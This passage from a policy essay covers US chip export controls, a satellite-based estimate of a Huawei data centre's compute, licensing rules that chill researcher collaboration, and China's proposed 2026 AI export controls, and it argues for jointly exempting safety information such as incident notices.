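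The records cover only chips that depend on American technology and pass through legal channels. As Huawei's share grows, they will cover less of China's computing power. Outsiders can partly fill this gap with satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on the roofs of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate the number of chips inside. They estimated the site's computing power to be equal to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of that of the largest American site.

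The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, a roughly fourfold spread. An estimate like this can rule out a secret Chinese equal of the biggest American data centres, but it is too rough to enforce a treaty limit without inspectors. Controls that push China towards its own chips therefore make an eventual agreement depend more on Chinese consent. Controls on chipmaking machines reduce that dependence by keeping the number of factories able to make advanced chips small.

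### Researchers and the law

American export law treats giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreign citizen as an export, even when the conversation is in California. Published research is exempt, so two scientists need no licence to write a paper on testing models. But an American engineer would need one to explain the unpublished design of a controlled chip to a Chinese colleague. People who are unsure whether they need a licence may avoid the conversation altogether.

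There is little good evidence on how often export controls lead researchers to give up lawful cooperation. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 65 percent said they were worried about collaborating with China. They had lived through a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage, which ended in 2022, so their answers are better evidence of fear of prosecution than of the effects of chip rules. Still, the survey suggests that people can give up lawful work long before a rule requires them to. The Commerce Department could reduce the problem at little expense by publishing a list of safety subjects that need no licence, such as incident formats and test procedures.

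### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reports that exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

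Officials in Beijing evidently share the American fear of leaks now that Chinese companies have methods worth protecting. They make a similar distinction between published knowledge, which rivals already have, and unpublished knowledge. They have also left open the kind of remote access that makes distillation possible.

A joint project on unpublished safety methods might soon need permission from both governments. If a Chinese laboratory found a better way to monitor AI agents, its engineers could publish it freely but might need a licence to explain it privately to Americans before publication. The United States would then lose early access to the method because of a Chinese rule similar to its own. The simplest remedy would be for the two governments to agree in their dialogue on a short list of safety information exempt from both sides' controls, starting with the required contents of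 an incident notice.
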